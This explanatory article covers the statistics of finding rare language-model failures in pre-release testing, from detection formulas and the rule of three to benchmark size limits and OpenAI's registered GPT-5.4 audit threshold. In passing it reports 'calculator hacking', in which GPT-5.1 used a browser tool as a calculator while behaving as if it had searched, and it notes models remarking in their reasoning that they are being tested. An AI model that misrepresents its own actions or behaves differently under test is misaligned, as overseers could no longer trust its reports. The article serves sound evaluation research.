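# How many interactions does it take to find a rare language model failure?

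## What is a rare failure, and what exactly is being counted?

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then on examples and ratings of good replies, until it can hold a conversation, write software or operate other programs. Before a release, staff, contractors and automated scripts send the new model messages and check its replies for faults such as invented facts, dangerous instructions and false claims about its own work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set has hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use receive billions a day.

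A failure is a reply or action that the developer would not accept under some stated rule. It is rare when a test of ordinary size will probably miss it but public use produces it repeatedly. For example, if a failure appears once in a million messages, a test of 5,000 messages has about a 0.5% chance of containing it, while a service that handles a billion messages a day produces it about a thousand times daily.

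Researchers usually count interactions, also called turns. An interaction is one user message and the model's reply, and a conversation can contain dozens of them.

### One input, many possible answers

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one; at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely. A reply of several hundred tokens takes several hundred picks, and an unlikely pick early on can change the rest of the reply.

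Temperature 0 should in principle make a model's replies repeatable, but in practice it often doesn't. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The replies differed because the server processes many people's requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds and rounds numbers. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Both answers are fine, but if the rarer one had been a serious error, a tester who asked once would have had less than a 1 in 100 chance of seeing it.

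Models waver in the same way on harmful requests, where it matters more. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four open models, 20 times each, across four temperatures. A second model judged each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests flipped, meaning they got more than one label across the 20 tries. Some of this came from changing the temperature, but 13–24% still flipped in five tries at a fixed temperature of 1.0. Judge noise also contributed, accounting for at least 9 of one model's 81 flips at temperature 0, so the true instability is somewhat lower than these rates. The models tested also had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones most people use. Still, a single try is a poor guide to what such a model will do with a given request.

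Larsen's flips also varied by topic, with requests for copyrighted text flipping the most and the few prompts about self-harm hardly flipping at all. Each input has its own chance of producing a bad answer, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. Whether a test finds a failure therefore depends on chance in both which input arrives and which answer the model samples.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, wrote this down for benchmark scores, and their formula works just as well for failures. Let μ be the average chance of failure over all inputs and σ² the variance of that chance from one input to another. A tester who tries *n* inputs and collects *k* answers to each gets an estimate of μ whose variance is

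(μ − μ² − σ²) / (*n* × *k*) + σ² / *n*.

The left-hand term comes from sampling answers, and it shrinks towards zero with more answers per input. The right-hand term comes from sampling inputs. It doesn't depend on *k*, so asking the same questions again doesn't change it.

In an invented example, two models each fail in 1 of every 1,000 interactions. The first has a scattered fault, so any input draws a bad answer 1 time in 1,000. The second has a concentrated fault, so 1 input in 1,000 always draws a bad answer and the rest never do. If a tester sends each model 100 different inputs, ten times each, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 63% for the scattered fault and about 10% for the concentrated one. If the tester instead sends 1,000 different inputs once each, the chance is about 63% for both. The two tests have the same volume, meaning the number of interactions whatever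 they contain, but differ in diversity, meaning how widely the people, tasks, languages, tools and conversation lengths in a sample vary.

The evidence on which kind of fault is more common in real models is indirect. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, found that quality scores on a common conversation benchmark varied more between test scenarios than between answers to the same scenario, and that the variation between answers shrank as models got stronger. These were scores on a scale of 1 to 10, not counts of rare failures. If the pattern carries over to rare failures, the faults of strong models should look more like the concentrated kind, and the choice of inputs should matter more than repetition.

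### A rate of what?

A failure rate is the share of interactions, or of some other named unit, in which a given failure occurs. It depends at least as much on what people choose to count as on the model, though they quote it as a property of the model alone.

The failure rate calculated from the same set of answers depends on which answers count as failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each through several models at temperature 0. When only harmful replies counted, Google's small Gemma 3N model failed in 5.4% of its 9,000 answers and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 1.3%, a ratio of about four. Including answers in which a model should have refused but did not raised Gemma's rate to 19.5% and GPT-OSS's to 1.7%, a ratio of eleven. Including gibberish as well raised GPT-OSS's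 rate to 7.8% and left Gemma's unchanged, which cut the ratio to two and a half.

The choice of unit can change the failure rate even more. Suppose the model fails once in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and each conversation lasts 20 turns. The rate per turn is then 1 in 20,000. If a million people each have one such conversation a day for thirty days, and the failures are spread among them at random, about 3% of those people will encounter at least one failure.

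| Unit | Total in the month | With a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 600 million | 30,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Conversations | 30 million | 30,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Users | 1 million | about 29,600 | about 1 in 34 |

All three rates are correct, so a developer could accurately publish the top one and a newspaper the bottom one. But only calculating the bottom rate requires assuming that the fault isn't concentrated on particular users. If it affects 1 user in 1,000 (people who write in one particular language, say) and occurs in all their conversations, the month still contains 30,000 failures, but 1,000 people get all of them, thirty each. The rate per turn is the same whether many users see an occasional failure or a few users see one in every conversation.

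Agents also make the unit being counted larger. An agent is a model that does a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a command line. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that a typical run can involve hundreds of calls. At 1 failure per 20,000 calls, a run of 200 calls goes wrong about 1 time in 100.

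Real figures show the same spread. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. These figures describe what users wrote, not how often the model replied badly. The figures for suicide, 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, aren't directly comparable because the user figure covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts.

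Every rate also holds only for a particular input distribution, meaning how often each kind of input turns up among a given group of testers or users. A rate measured under one distribution can be badly off under another. OpenAI scored its then-current GPT-5 model as meeting the company's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide, so 9% fell short. Its staff had picked the conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and the company warned that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. If conversations that hard made up 1 in 10,000 public ones, this fault would appear in about 9 public conversations per million. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a related distinction in its guidance on the statistics of AI evaluation, between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions.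 Chance affects an estimate of the first only through the answers the model happens to give, while an estimate of the second also depends on which questions were drawn. A developer about to release a model needs the second.

### Seeing, estimating, discovering

Catching a failure in testing can mean seeing a known failure happen once, estimating how often it happens, or discovering a kind of failure that nobody had thought to look for.

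Sometimes it is enough to see a failure once. Jones and colleagues give the example of instructions for making chlorine gas, where the stakes are high enough that a single successful request is already harmful. Rarer failures take more interactions to find, but the search can end after one clear case.

Estimating a failure rate takes many bad replies. If a tester finds exactly one failure in 20,000 turns, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 790,000 to 1 in 3,600. That one failure proves that the problem exists, but it is nearly useless for predicting how many users will run into it. Estimating a rate also requires a consistent way of measuring it. Williams and colleagues wrote a set of grading instructions for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, froze them before looking at public traffic from the new model, and expressed every result per 100,000 turns, so that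 the forecast and the later count could be compared.

Discovery is harder to plan, because nobody can write grading instructions for a failure they haven't imagined. A failure class is one kind of failure, such as inventing a source, with its own rate. A new model can introduce a new class. GPT-5.1 introduced what OpenAI's researchers named "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on the kind of conversations they would have had before release, and report that it would have surfaced the behaviour. They rightly call this limited evidence, because it is one case, found in hindsight, of a fairly common behaviour.

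For a test to reveal a new class of failure, the failure has to occur during the test and a person or program has to recognise it. Williams and colleagues treat occurrence as a problem of sample size and recognition as a problem of auditing, and the two probabilities multiply. Suppose a new fault occurs once in 20,000 turns and a test covers 100,000. The fault will almost certainly occur, about five times on average. If the audit has a 10% chance of noticing each instance, the chance that anyone learns of the fault is only about 39%. Even that estimate is generous, because it assumes that noticing one instance is independent of noticing another. A reviewer who doesn't see what is wrong with the first instance will probably miss it in the fifth too.

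A more sensitive audit produces more false alarms. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. If a detector checks a million turns that contain 50 real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good replies, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so at best 1 flagged reply in 200 is a real failure. Using the share of flagged replies as the failure rate would overstate that rate by a factor of about 200.

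### Too few tests, or tests too much alike?

Jones and colleagues distinguish two reasons a test can miss a failure that later appears in public use. The testers' inputs may differ from the public's, so that inputs which trigger the failure hardly ever come up, or they may match the public's but be too few. Williams and colleagues found both limits in their own method, which replays past users' conversations with a new model. A replay of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. A larger replay may not help if the new model has abilities that were never used in the old conversations.

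Testing can miss failures because it includes too few interactions or because the interactions are too similar, and these limits call for different remedies. A developer can address the first by generating millions of test messages by machine, and can calculate from the probability of rare events how many are enough. When the interactions are too similar, another million messages from the same few hundred testers, or from the same script, may add almost nothing, and the test needs other people with other purposes. The question is whether limited testing can find the failures that public use would reveal and, where it can't, how much of the shortfall comes from the number of interactions and how much from their similarity.

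## How many interactions are needed to see a failure of a given frequency?

Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of interactions, and a tester runs *n* of them, picking each one independently from the same input distribution. A single interaction goes well with probability 1 − *p*, two in a row go well with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *n* go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

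1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure rate is 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 interactions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of seeing at least one is about 63%. These chances are almost the same for any rarer failure when the number of interactions is one divided by the failure rate. For example, a tester who runs a million interactions will miss a one-in-a-million failure more than a third of the time.

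To find how many interactions are enough, the tester chooses the chance of a sighting, *c*, and solves for *n*:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the answer reduces to a constant divided by the failure rate: 0.69/*p* for an even chance, 3.0/*p* for 95% and 4.6/*p* for 99%. The constant is the number of failures that a test of that size would contain on average, *n* × *p*, which statisticians call the expected count. A test that would contain three failures on average contains none about 5% of the time.

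| Failure rate (per interaction) | Interactions for a 50% chance of a sighting | For 95% | For 99% | Chance that 10,000 interactions show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 300,000 | 461,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 1.0% |
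| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 30 million | 46 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 69 million | 300 million | 461 million | 0.01% |

A test of 10,000 interactions is almost certain to show a failure that occurs once in 1,000 interactions, but has only a 1% chance of showing one that occurs once in a million. When the expected number of failures is far below one, the chance of seeing any is nearly equal to that number (10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01), so doubling the test to 20,000 interactions only raises the chance to 2%. Williams and colleagues imagine a catastrophe that occurs once in every 10 million conversations. Replaying 1 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of showing it, and a 95% chance would require replaying about 30 million.

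Raising the chance of seeing a failure from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more interactions, while looking for a failure ten times as rare takes ten times as many.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to safety benchmarks, the fixed lists of harmful prompts that developers send to a model before release. A model that produces harmful output on 1 prompt in 100 has less than a 5% chance of producing none in 299 prompts. AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 prompts, is therefore large enough for a harm that common. If the harm occurs on 1 prompt in 1,000, it has only a 41% chance of appearing in 520 prompts. After checking eight benchmark suites, Kaur concludes that they are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

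Drug trials face the same problem. Onakpoya (2017), in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, calculates that investigators need 3,000 subjects for a 95% chance of detecting even one case of a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000. Most medicines reach the market after studies in relatively few people, so Onakpoya considers it very important to keep monitoring them after release. The figure of 3,000 assumes that the reaction doesn't normally happen without the drug. If it does, one case among the subjects is little evidence that the drug caused it. Likewise, if an old model invented sources, one invented source from a new model is little evidence that the new model behaves differently. The formula gives the chance of seeing a failure, but showing that a failure has become more common requires comparing two rates.

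### What a clean test establishes

In practice the tester doesn't know *p*, but does know *n* and often that the test was clean, meaning it showed no failures. Solving the detection formula for *p* gives the failure rates compatible with a clean test.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) answers this question for surgical operations. It finds the highest risk *p* at which *n* operations would still have a 5% chance of producing no adverse event, by setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is above 30. This is the rule of three: after *n* independent interactions with no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For example, 10,000 interactions without a failure put the rate below 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. If the true rate were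 higher, more than 95% of tests of this size would contain at least one failure.

The rule of three comes from medical statistics. In 1981, T. A. Louis published a short note on confidence intervals after observing no successes. J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand made the rule known to doctors in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples include a surgeon who has never lost a patient and an airline that has never had a fatal accident. Eypasch and his co-authors wrote their reminder in 1995 because surgeons were claiming zero deaths for new keyhole operations. They applied the rule to published series of gallbladder and appendix removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in the largest series and 12% in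 the smallest.

Doctors needed a special rule because the textbook confidence interval doesn't work when a test finds no failures. That interval is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, and the standard error depends on the observed rate. With no failures, both are zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero whether the test had five interactions or five million. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximate methods do not apply when a study records no adverse events, and that studies rarely reported an interval in that case.

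The exact method is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Its upper end is the highest failure rate at which a test would have a small chance, usually 5% or 2.5%, of producing as few failures as it did. With zero failures in *n* interactions and a 5% chance, the upper end is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which the rule of three approximates. For 20 clean interactions, the exact bound is 13.9% and the rule of three gives 15%. For the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the two are 0.574% and 0.577%. The rule of three always gives a slightly higher bound, but the difference is negligible for any test large enough to matter here.

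Two analysts can publish upper bounds that differ by almost a quarter for the same test with zero failures, both labeled "95%". GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a two-sided 95% interval normally leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With zero failures, the lower bound is zero and can't be too high, so software that reports a "95%" interval really gives 97.5% confidence. The upper bound is then about 3.7/*n*, instead of the 3/*n* that 95% confidence gives.

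*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) also uses the exact bound, to check an AI evaluation protocol for false signals. The researchers ran the protocol on 20 components where it should have found nothing. It recorded 0 signals, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false signal rate. The check passed because this limit was below the 20% tolerance they had fixed beforehand. They add that the result bounds false signals only for the kinds of component they sampled, and that it does not mean the evaluator has no false positives. Counting the same data more finely gives 0 in 54 and a limit of 5.4%, but the researchers treat that result as descriptive and base their verdict on the 20 components.

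A simulation in Decision Science News' *Another rule of three, this one in statistics* helps explain what "95% confidence" means. Simulated inspectors check products from a factory line until they find a defect, and each calculates the interval from 0 to 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of good products before the defect. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of three defect rates, about 95% of the intervals contained the true rate. When the inspectors stopped halfway to the first defect instead, more than 99.7% of the intervals contained it. If the true rate is *p*, the interval misses it only when the clean run lasts longer than 3/*p* checks, which happens about 5% of the time. For an inspector who stops halfway, the interval misses only when the first defect is more than 6/*p* checks away, which happens about 0.25% of the time. The 95% is how often the interval contains the true rate when the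 clean run is as long as it can be, so the true rate can easily be far below the bound.

### Why 3/*n* is not an estimate

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but people tend to treat it as an estimate of the rate. Suppose two teams test the same model and see no failures, one team in 1,000 interactions and the other in 100,000. Their bounds are 3 in 1,000 and 3 in 100,000, and they differ only because one test was a hundred times larger. Likewise, if two models each show no failures, ranking them by their bounds only ranks them by how many interactions each was tested on.

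A ceiling is also a poor estimate to use in another calculation. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which radiologists switch to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the ceiling on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one, while the rate that best fits the data is zero. Using the ceiling as an estimate would lead someone to reject the new agent, and using zero would lead them to call it perfectly safe, but 167 patients are too few to justify either conclusion.

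Smith, one of the three authors, faced this problem when his newborn daughter Casey became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate is the rule-of-three ceiling, 3 in 13,000, the chance that Casey had the disorder is 1.8%. If the rate is zero, the chance is 100%. Smith and his co-authors used advice from medical experts as well as the clean record to estimate a rate of 1 in 14,000, which makes the chance 5.3%. The ceiling looks cautious, but it gives a chance of disorder only about a third as high as theirs. Similarly, if an automated grader passes 13,000 good replies without a false alarm and then flags one, a developer who assumes the highest plausible false-positive rate will find the flag easier to dismiss.

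Forecasts of public failures go wrong in a similar way. Broadwater predicts the number of failures by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. If a test of 10,000 interactions finds no failures, the measured rate is zero and so is the forecast. With the ceiling of 3 in 10,000 instead, the forecast for a service that handles a billion messages a day is up to 300,000 failures daily. The test alone gives no reason to prefer any figure between zero and 300,000.

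### When one sighting is not enough

The first failure changes the 95% interval only modestly. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook imagines someone who watches thousands of dogs and finally sees one with two tails. If that is dog number *N*, the best estimate of the rate jumps from zero to 1/*N*, and the upper end of the interval rises from 3/*N* to about 4.7/*N*, while the lower end rises from 0 to about 0.1/*N*. For one failure in 20,000 turns, the new interval is roughly 1 in 190,000 to 1 in 4,300. The Clopper-Pearson interval given earlier for the same result is wider, from 1 in 790,000 to 1 in 3,600, because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. Cook's method starts from a mild assumption about which rates are plausible and doesn't provide that guarantee.

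A single odd reply also seldom persuades anyone that a pattern exists. A reviewer may put it down to an ambiguous question or an overzealous grader, and move on. If reviewers only recognise a failure class after *m* sightings, the test has to be large enough to produce *m* of them. When failures are rare and independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* failures depends only on the expected count λ = *n* × *p*:

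e^(−λ) × λᵏ / *k*!

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least two failures, a tester needs enough interactions for the expected number of failures, λ, to be about 4.7. At that value, the chances of seeing no failures and exactly one failure add up to e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 5%. The same method works for three or more failures, with more terms in the sum.

| Sightings required | Expected count for a 95% chance | Expected count for a 99% chance | Interactions for a 95% chance at a rate of 1 in 1 million |
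|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.0 million |
| 2 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 4.7 million |
| 5 | 9.2 | 11.6 | 9.2 million |
| 10 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 15.7 million |

Seeing a failure ten times takes only about five times as many interactions as seeing it once, because chance variation shrinks relative to the count as the count grows. A test expected to produce ten failures isn't long enough, since it produces ten or more only 54% of the time.

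If reviewers act only after seeing a failure several times, a test of fixed size is less likely to alert them to it. Three million interactions have a 95% chance of showing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, an 80% chance of showing it at least twice, an 18% chance of showing it at least five times and a 0.1% chance of showing it at least ten times. A developer who plans the test for one sighting will almost certainly not learn about the failure if reviewers react only to the tenth.

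The 95% column also gives upper bounds on the failure rate for tests that found failures. The expected count needed to see *m* failures is also the upper bound on the expected count after a test that found *m* − 1. If a test of *n* interactions finds exactly one failure, the rate is therefore below 4.7/*n* with 95% confidence, and if it finds four, the rate is below 9.2/*n*.

Testers who pool their reports can find a failure that each of them has seen too rarely to recognize as a pattern. Onakpoya asks trial investigators to report every rare adverse event, even when it gives no signal in their own trial, because analyzing several trials together may reveal the pattern. Similarly, if ten testers each see the same kind of strange reply once, somebody has to compare their notes to learn that it happened ten times.

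### OpenAI's threshold for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used a calculation of this kind in a prediction that they registered publicly before looking at the results. Their hypothesis H3 was that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT at or above a certain rate. They tested it on real traffic from the model's second and third weeks in public use. Graders labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so the sample was about 700,000 turns, each from a different conversation. They had to work out the lowest rate at which a new kind of failure would still be very likely to appear in this sample.

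They assumed that their audit, an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour followed by a review of the results, would recognise any new class that occurred at least ten times. For a single class and a 5% risk of missing it, the table above gives 15.7 expected occurrences, which in 700,000 turns is a rate of 2.2 in 100,000.

But there could be several new classes at once. If there are ten, each with a 5% chance of being missed, the chance of missing at least one is about 40% if the misses are independent and at most 50% otherwise. The researchers therefore assumed that there were at most ten new classes and divided the 5% equally, allowing each class a 0.5% chance of being missed. This keeps the chance of missing any of them to at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are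 related (the union bound).

Finally, the probability of nine or fewer sightings is 0.5% when the expected count is 20.0. Dividing that count by 700,000 gives 2.86 in 100,000, or 1 in 35,000, which is the threshold Williams and colleagues registered.

Applying the rule of three to the same 700,000 turns gives 3 in 700,000, or about 1 in 233,000. That is nearly seven times lower, and the table shows why.

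| What the test must do | Expected count needed | Detectable rate in 700,000 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Show 1 known class once | 3.0 | 1 in 233,000 |
| Show each of 10 classes once | 5.3 | 1 in 132,000 |
| Show 1 class ten times | 15.7 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Show each of 10 classes ten times | 20.0 | 1 in 35,000 |

Every row allows a total error of 5%. Requiring ten sightings accounts for most of the gap, raising the expected count from 3.0 to 15.7. Allowing for ten classes adds another 4.3. The rule of three suits a failure that someone has described in advance and would recognise the first time, such as working instructions for a weapon, but H3 concerned failures that nobody had described.

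The audit found no new type of misbehaviour in the GPT-5.4 traffic, which is consistent with H3. The threshold marks the rate above which the sample very probably contains enough cases, so rarer classes can still turn up. For example, OpenAI already tracked cases where the model's written reasoning mentions that it is being tested, which occurred at 2.2 per 100,000 turns in public use. That rate is below the threshold, but an unknown class with the same rate would still have had about a 94% chance of appearing at least ten times in the sample. At 1 in 100,000 turns, the chance of ten appearances falls to 17%. A one-in-a-million failure has only a 50% chance of appearing at all.

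The assumed number of classes hardly affects the result. With up to a hundred new classes instead of ten, the expected count would rise from 20.0 to 23.7 and the threshold would be about 1 in 29,500. The assumption that the audit recognises every class with ten or more cases matters far more, and the calculator hacking case is the only evidence for it. That behaviour's rate in public use was 11 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 35 for GPT-5.4, about four and twelve times the threshold for ten classes, so the case doesn't show whether the audit would recognise a class with only ten cases scattered among 700,000 replies.

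A weaker audit can detect only more frequent failures. If the audit flags only half of all cases and reviewers need ten flagged ones, the expected number of cases has to double to 40, and the detectable rate becomes 1 in 17,500 turns. If reviewers instead need fifty cases to see a pattern, the expected number is 70, and an audit of the same 700,000 turns can rule out only new classes of failure that occur more often than about 1 in 10,000 turns.

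## How much should a clean test change our minds?

A clean test of 10,000 interactions puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, no matter who built the model or how carefully. But the probability that the model is good enough to release also depends on what the person deciding had reason to believe before the test.

Bayes' rule combines what we believed before a test with the test result. It uses odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. To update on a result, we multiply the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a clean test, this ratio is how many times likelier a safe model is to finish the test without a failure than an unsafe one. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal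 for how engineers should argue that a system is safe, favours comparing evidence this way because people often find it easier to estimate how likely an observation is given a claim than how likely the claim is given the observation.

### Two models, one clean test

Kaur applied this to safety benchmarks in a July 2026 preprint. Kaur works at a security company, and the paper doesn't appear to have been peer reviewed, but Kaur describes its mathematics as elementary and the calculation is easy to check.

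Suppose a risky model produces harmful output on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. Kaur chose a halving because it is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The risky model has a 59% chance of producing no failures on 520 prompts, and the acceptable model has a 77% chance. A clean test is therefore only 1.3 times as likely from the acceptable model, so it multiplies the odds that the model is the risky one by 0.77. Someone who thought the two equally likely before the test should put the chance of the risky model at about 44% after it, which is hardly a reason to do anything differently.

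The same 520 prompts are worth much more when failures are common. If the risky model fails on 1 prompt in 100 and the acceptable one on 1 in 200, 138 clean prompts already halve the odds of the risky model and 458 cut them to a tenth. The general formula is

*n* ≈ −ln(τ) / (*p* × (1 − *r*)),

where *p* is the risky model's failure rate, *r* is the acceptable model's rate as a fraction of *p*, and τ is the factor that the odds have to shrink to. The number of prompts grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure.

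| Risky model's failure rate (the acceptable model's is half) | Odds of the risky model after 520 clean prompts | Odds of the risky model after exactly 1 failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | divide by 13.7 | divide by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | divide by 3.7 | divide by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | divide by 1.3 | multiply by 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | divide by 1.03 | multiply by 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | divide by 1.003 | multiply by 2.0 |

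In the top two rows, even a test with one failure is reassuring, because the risky model would have produced about five failures at a rate of 1 in 100 and two or three at 1 in 200. Kaur correctly concludes that a clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure when failures are common, and weaker when they are rare. In the top rows, though, both results favour the acceptable model. In the bottom rows, a clean test has almost no effect, while one failure doubles the odds that the model is risky, because a risky model is twice as likely to produce it.

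These numbers depend on the failure rate we assume for the acceptable model. If it never failed, 520 clean prompts at a risky rate of 1 in 1,000 would multiply the odds by 0.59 instead of 0.77. This assumption roughly halves the number of prompts needed, which doesn't help much when a test has a hundred times too few.

### The evidential ceiling

Kaur calls the largest factor by which one result can move the odds, within a fixed testing budget, the evidential ceiling. On a fixed list of prompts, the most reassuring result is zero failures, so the ceiling on reassurance is the likelihood ratio of a clean test at the largest size the developer can run. Suppose, as before, that the safer model fails half as often as the risky one. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean test can't halve the odds that the model is the risky one if the risky model fails less often than about 1 in 72,000.

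Relabelling or summarising the same answers later cannot raise the ceiling on how much a clean test should change our minds. A stricter grader can, in a sense, because counting borderline answers as failures makes failures more common and so easier to test for. But that only helps with severe failures if the rates of severe and borderline answers rise and fall together, which somebody would have to show.

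Kaur calls certification below this boundary impossible and advises developers to rely on other evidence there instead of asking for larger benchmarks. But the boundary depends on the budget, and with 10 million automated interactions it moves to about 1 in 7 million. Kaur grants that the claim of impossibility holds only if costs are similar to current ones and trials are roughly independent.

The eight public test suites in Kaur's audit run from 250 prompts to 2,100. All but the smallest are long enough to reliably detect a failure that occurs on 1 prompt in 100. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 would still get through the largest suite without a failure 12% of the time, and through StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. A model that fails on 1 prompt in 100,000 would get through even the largest suite without a failure 98% of the time.

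Showing that one model is safer than another is even harder. If a new version halves a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of a statistically significant improvement ranges from 15% to 59%, depending on the suite. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur assumed the same failure rates for every suite, so the audit compares the suites only by size. The suites also measure different things. The smallest consists of safe prompts that check whether a model refuses too much, and the largest is a multiple-choice test. The audit therefore gives a fair idea of how much a clean run of a given length can prove, but it isn't a ranking of the suites. Kaur also checked nine reports that developers had published about their models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. Readers can't calculate a likelihood ratio for the other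 results.

### What a wrong release costs

How far the odds need to shrink depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *L* be the cost of releasing a risky model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is the better bet once the odds of the risky model are below 1/*L*. If those odds were *O* before the test, the clean test has to multiply them by

τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*).

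Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. The test then has to cut those odds by a factor of 100. The middle column below gives Kaur's numbers, and the outer columns give results from the same formula for regulators who start out more trusting or more suspicious.

| Risky model's failure rate | Prompts needed if the odds of a risky model start at 1 to 9 | Even odds | 9 to 1 |
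|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 478 | 915 | 1,351 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,813 | 9,204 | 13,595 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48,156 | 92,097 | 136,038 |

The regulators in the outer columns disagree about the odds by a factor of 81, but the suspicious one needs less than three times as many prompts as the other. A tenfold change in the failure rate has a larger effect on the number of prompts needed.

A regulator who is confident enough in a model beforehand doesn't need to test it. If the regulator starts with odds of 1 to 100, the formula gives τ = 1, and the model can be released untested. The weak point of that decision is the basis for the regulator's initial confidence.

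Oddly, the example also treats releasing one model as 100 times worse than delaying it, and releasing the other as acceptable, even though their failure rates differ only twofold. If the acceptable model failed a tenth as often as the risky one, the number of prompts would fall from 915 to 509. The table is therefore useful mainly for orders of magnitude.

### Starting from ignorance

A more realistic prior, meaning a belief held before the test, spreads its probability over all possible failure rates, because real models don't come in just two kinds. People who want to assume as little as possible commonly use one of two priors. The uniform prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, and statisticians like it because the result doesn't depend on whether they write the rate as a probability, as odds or on some other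 scale.

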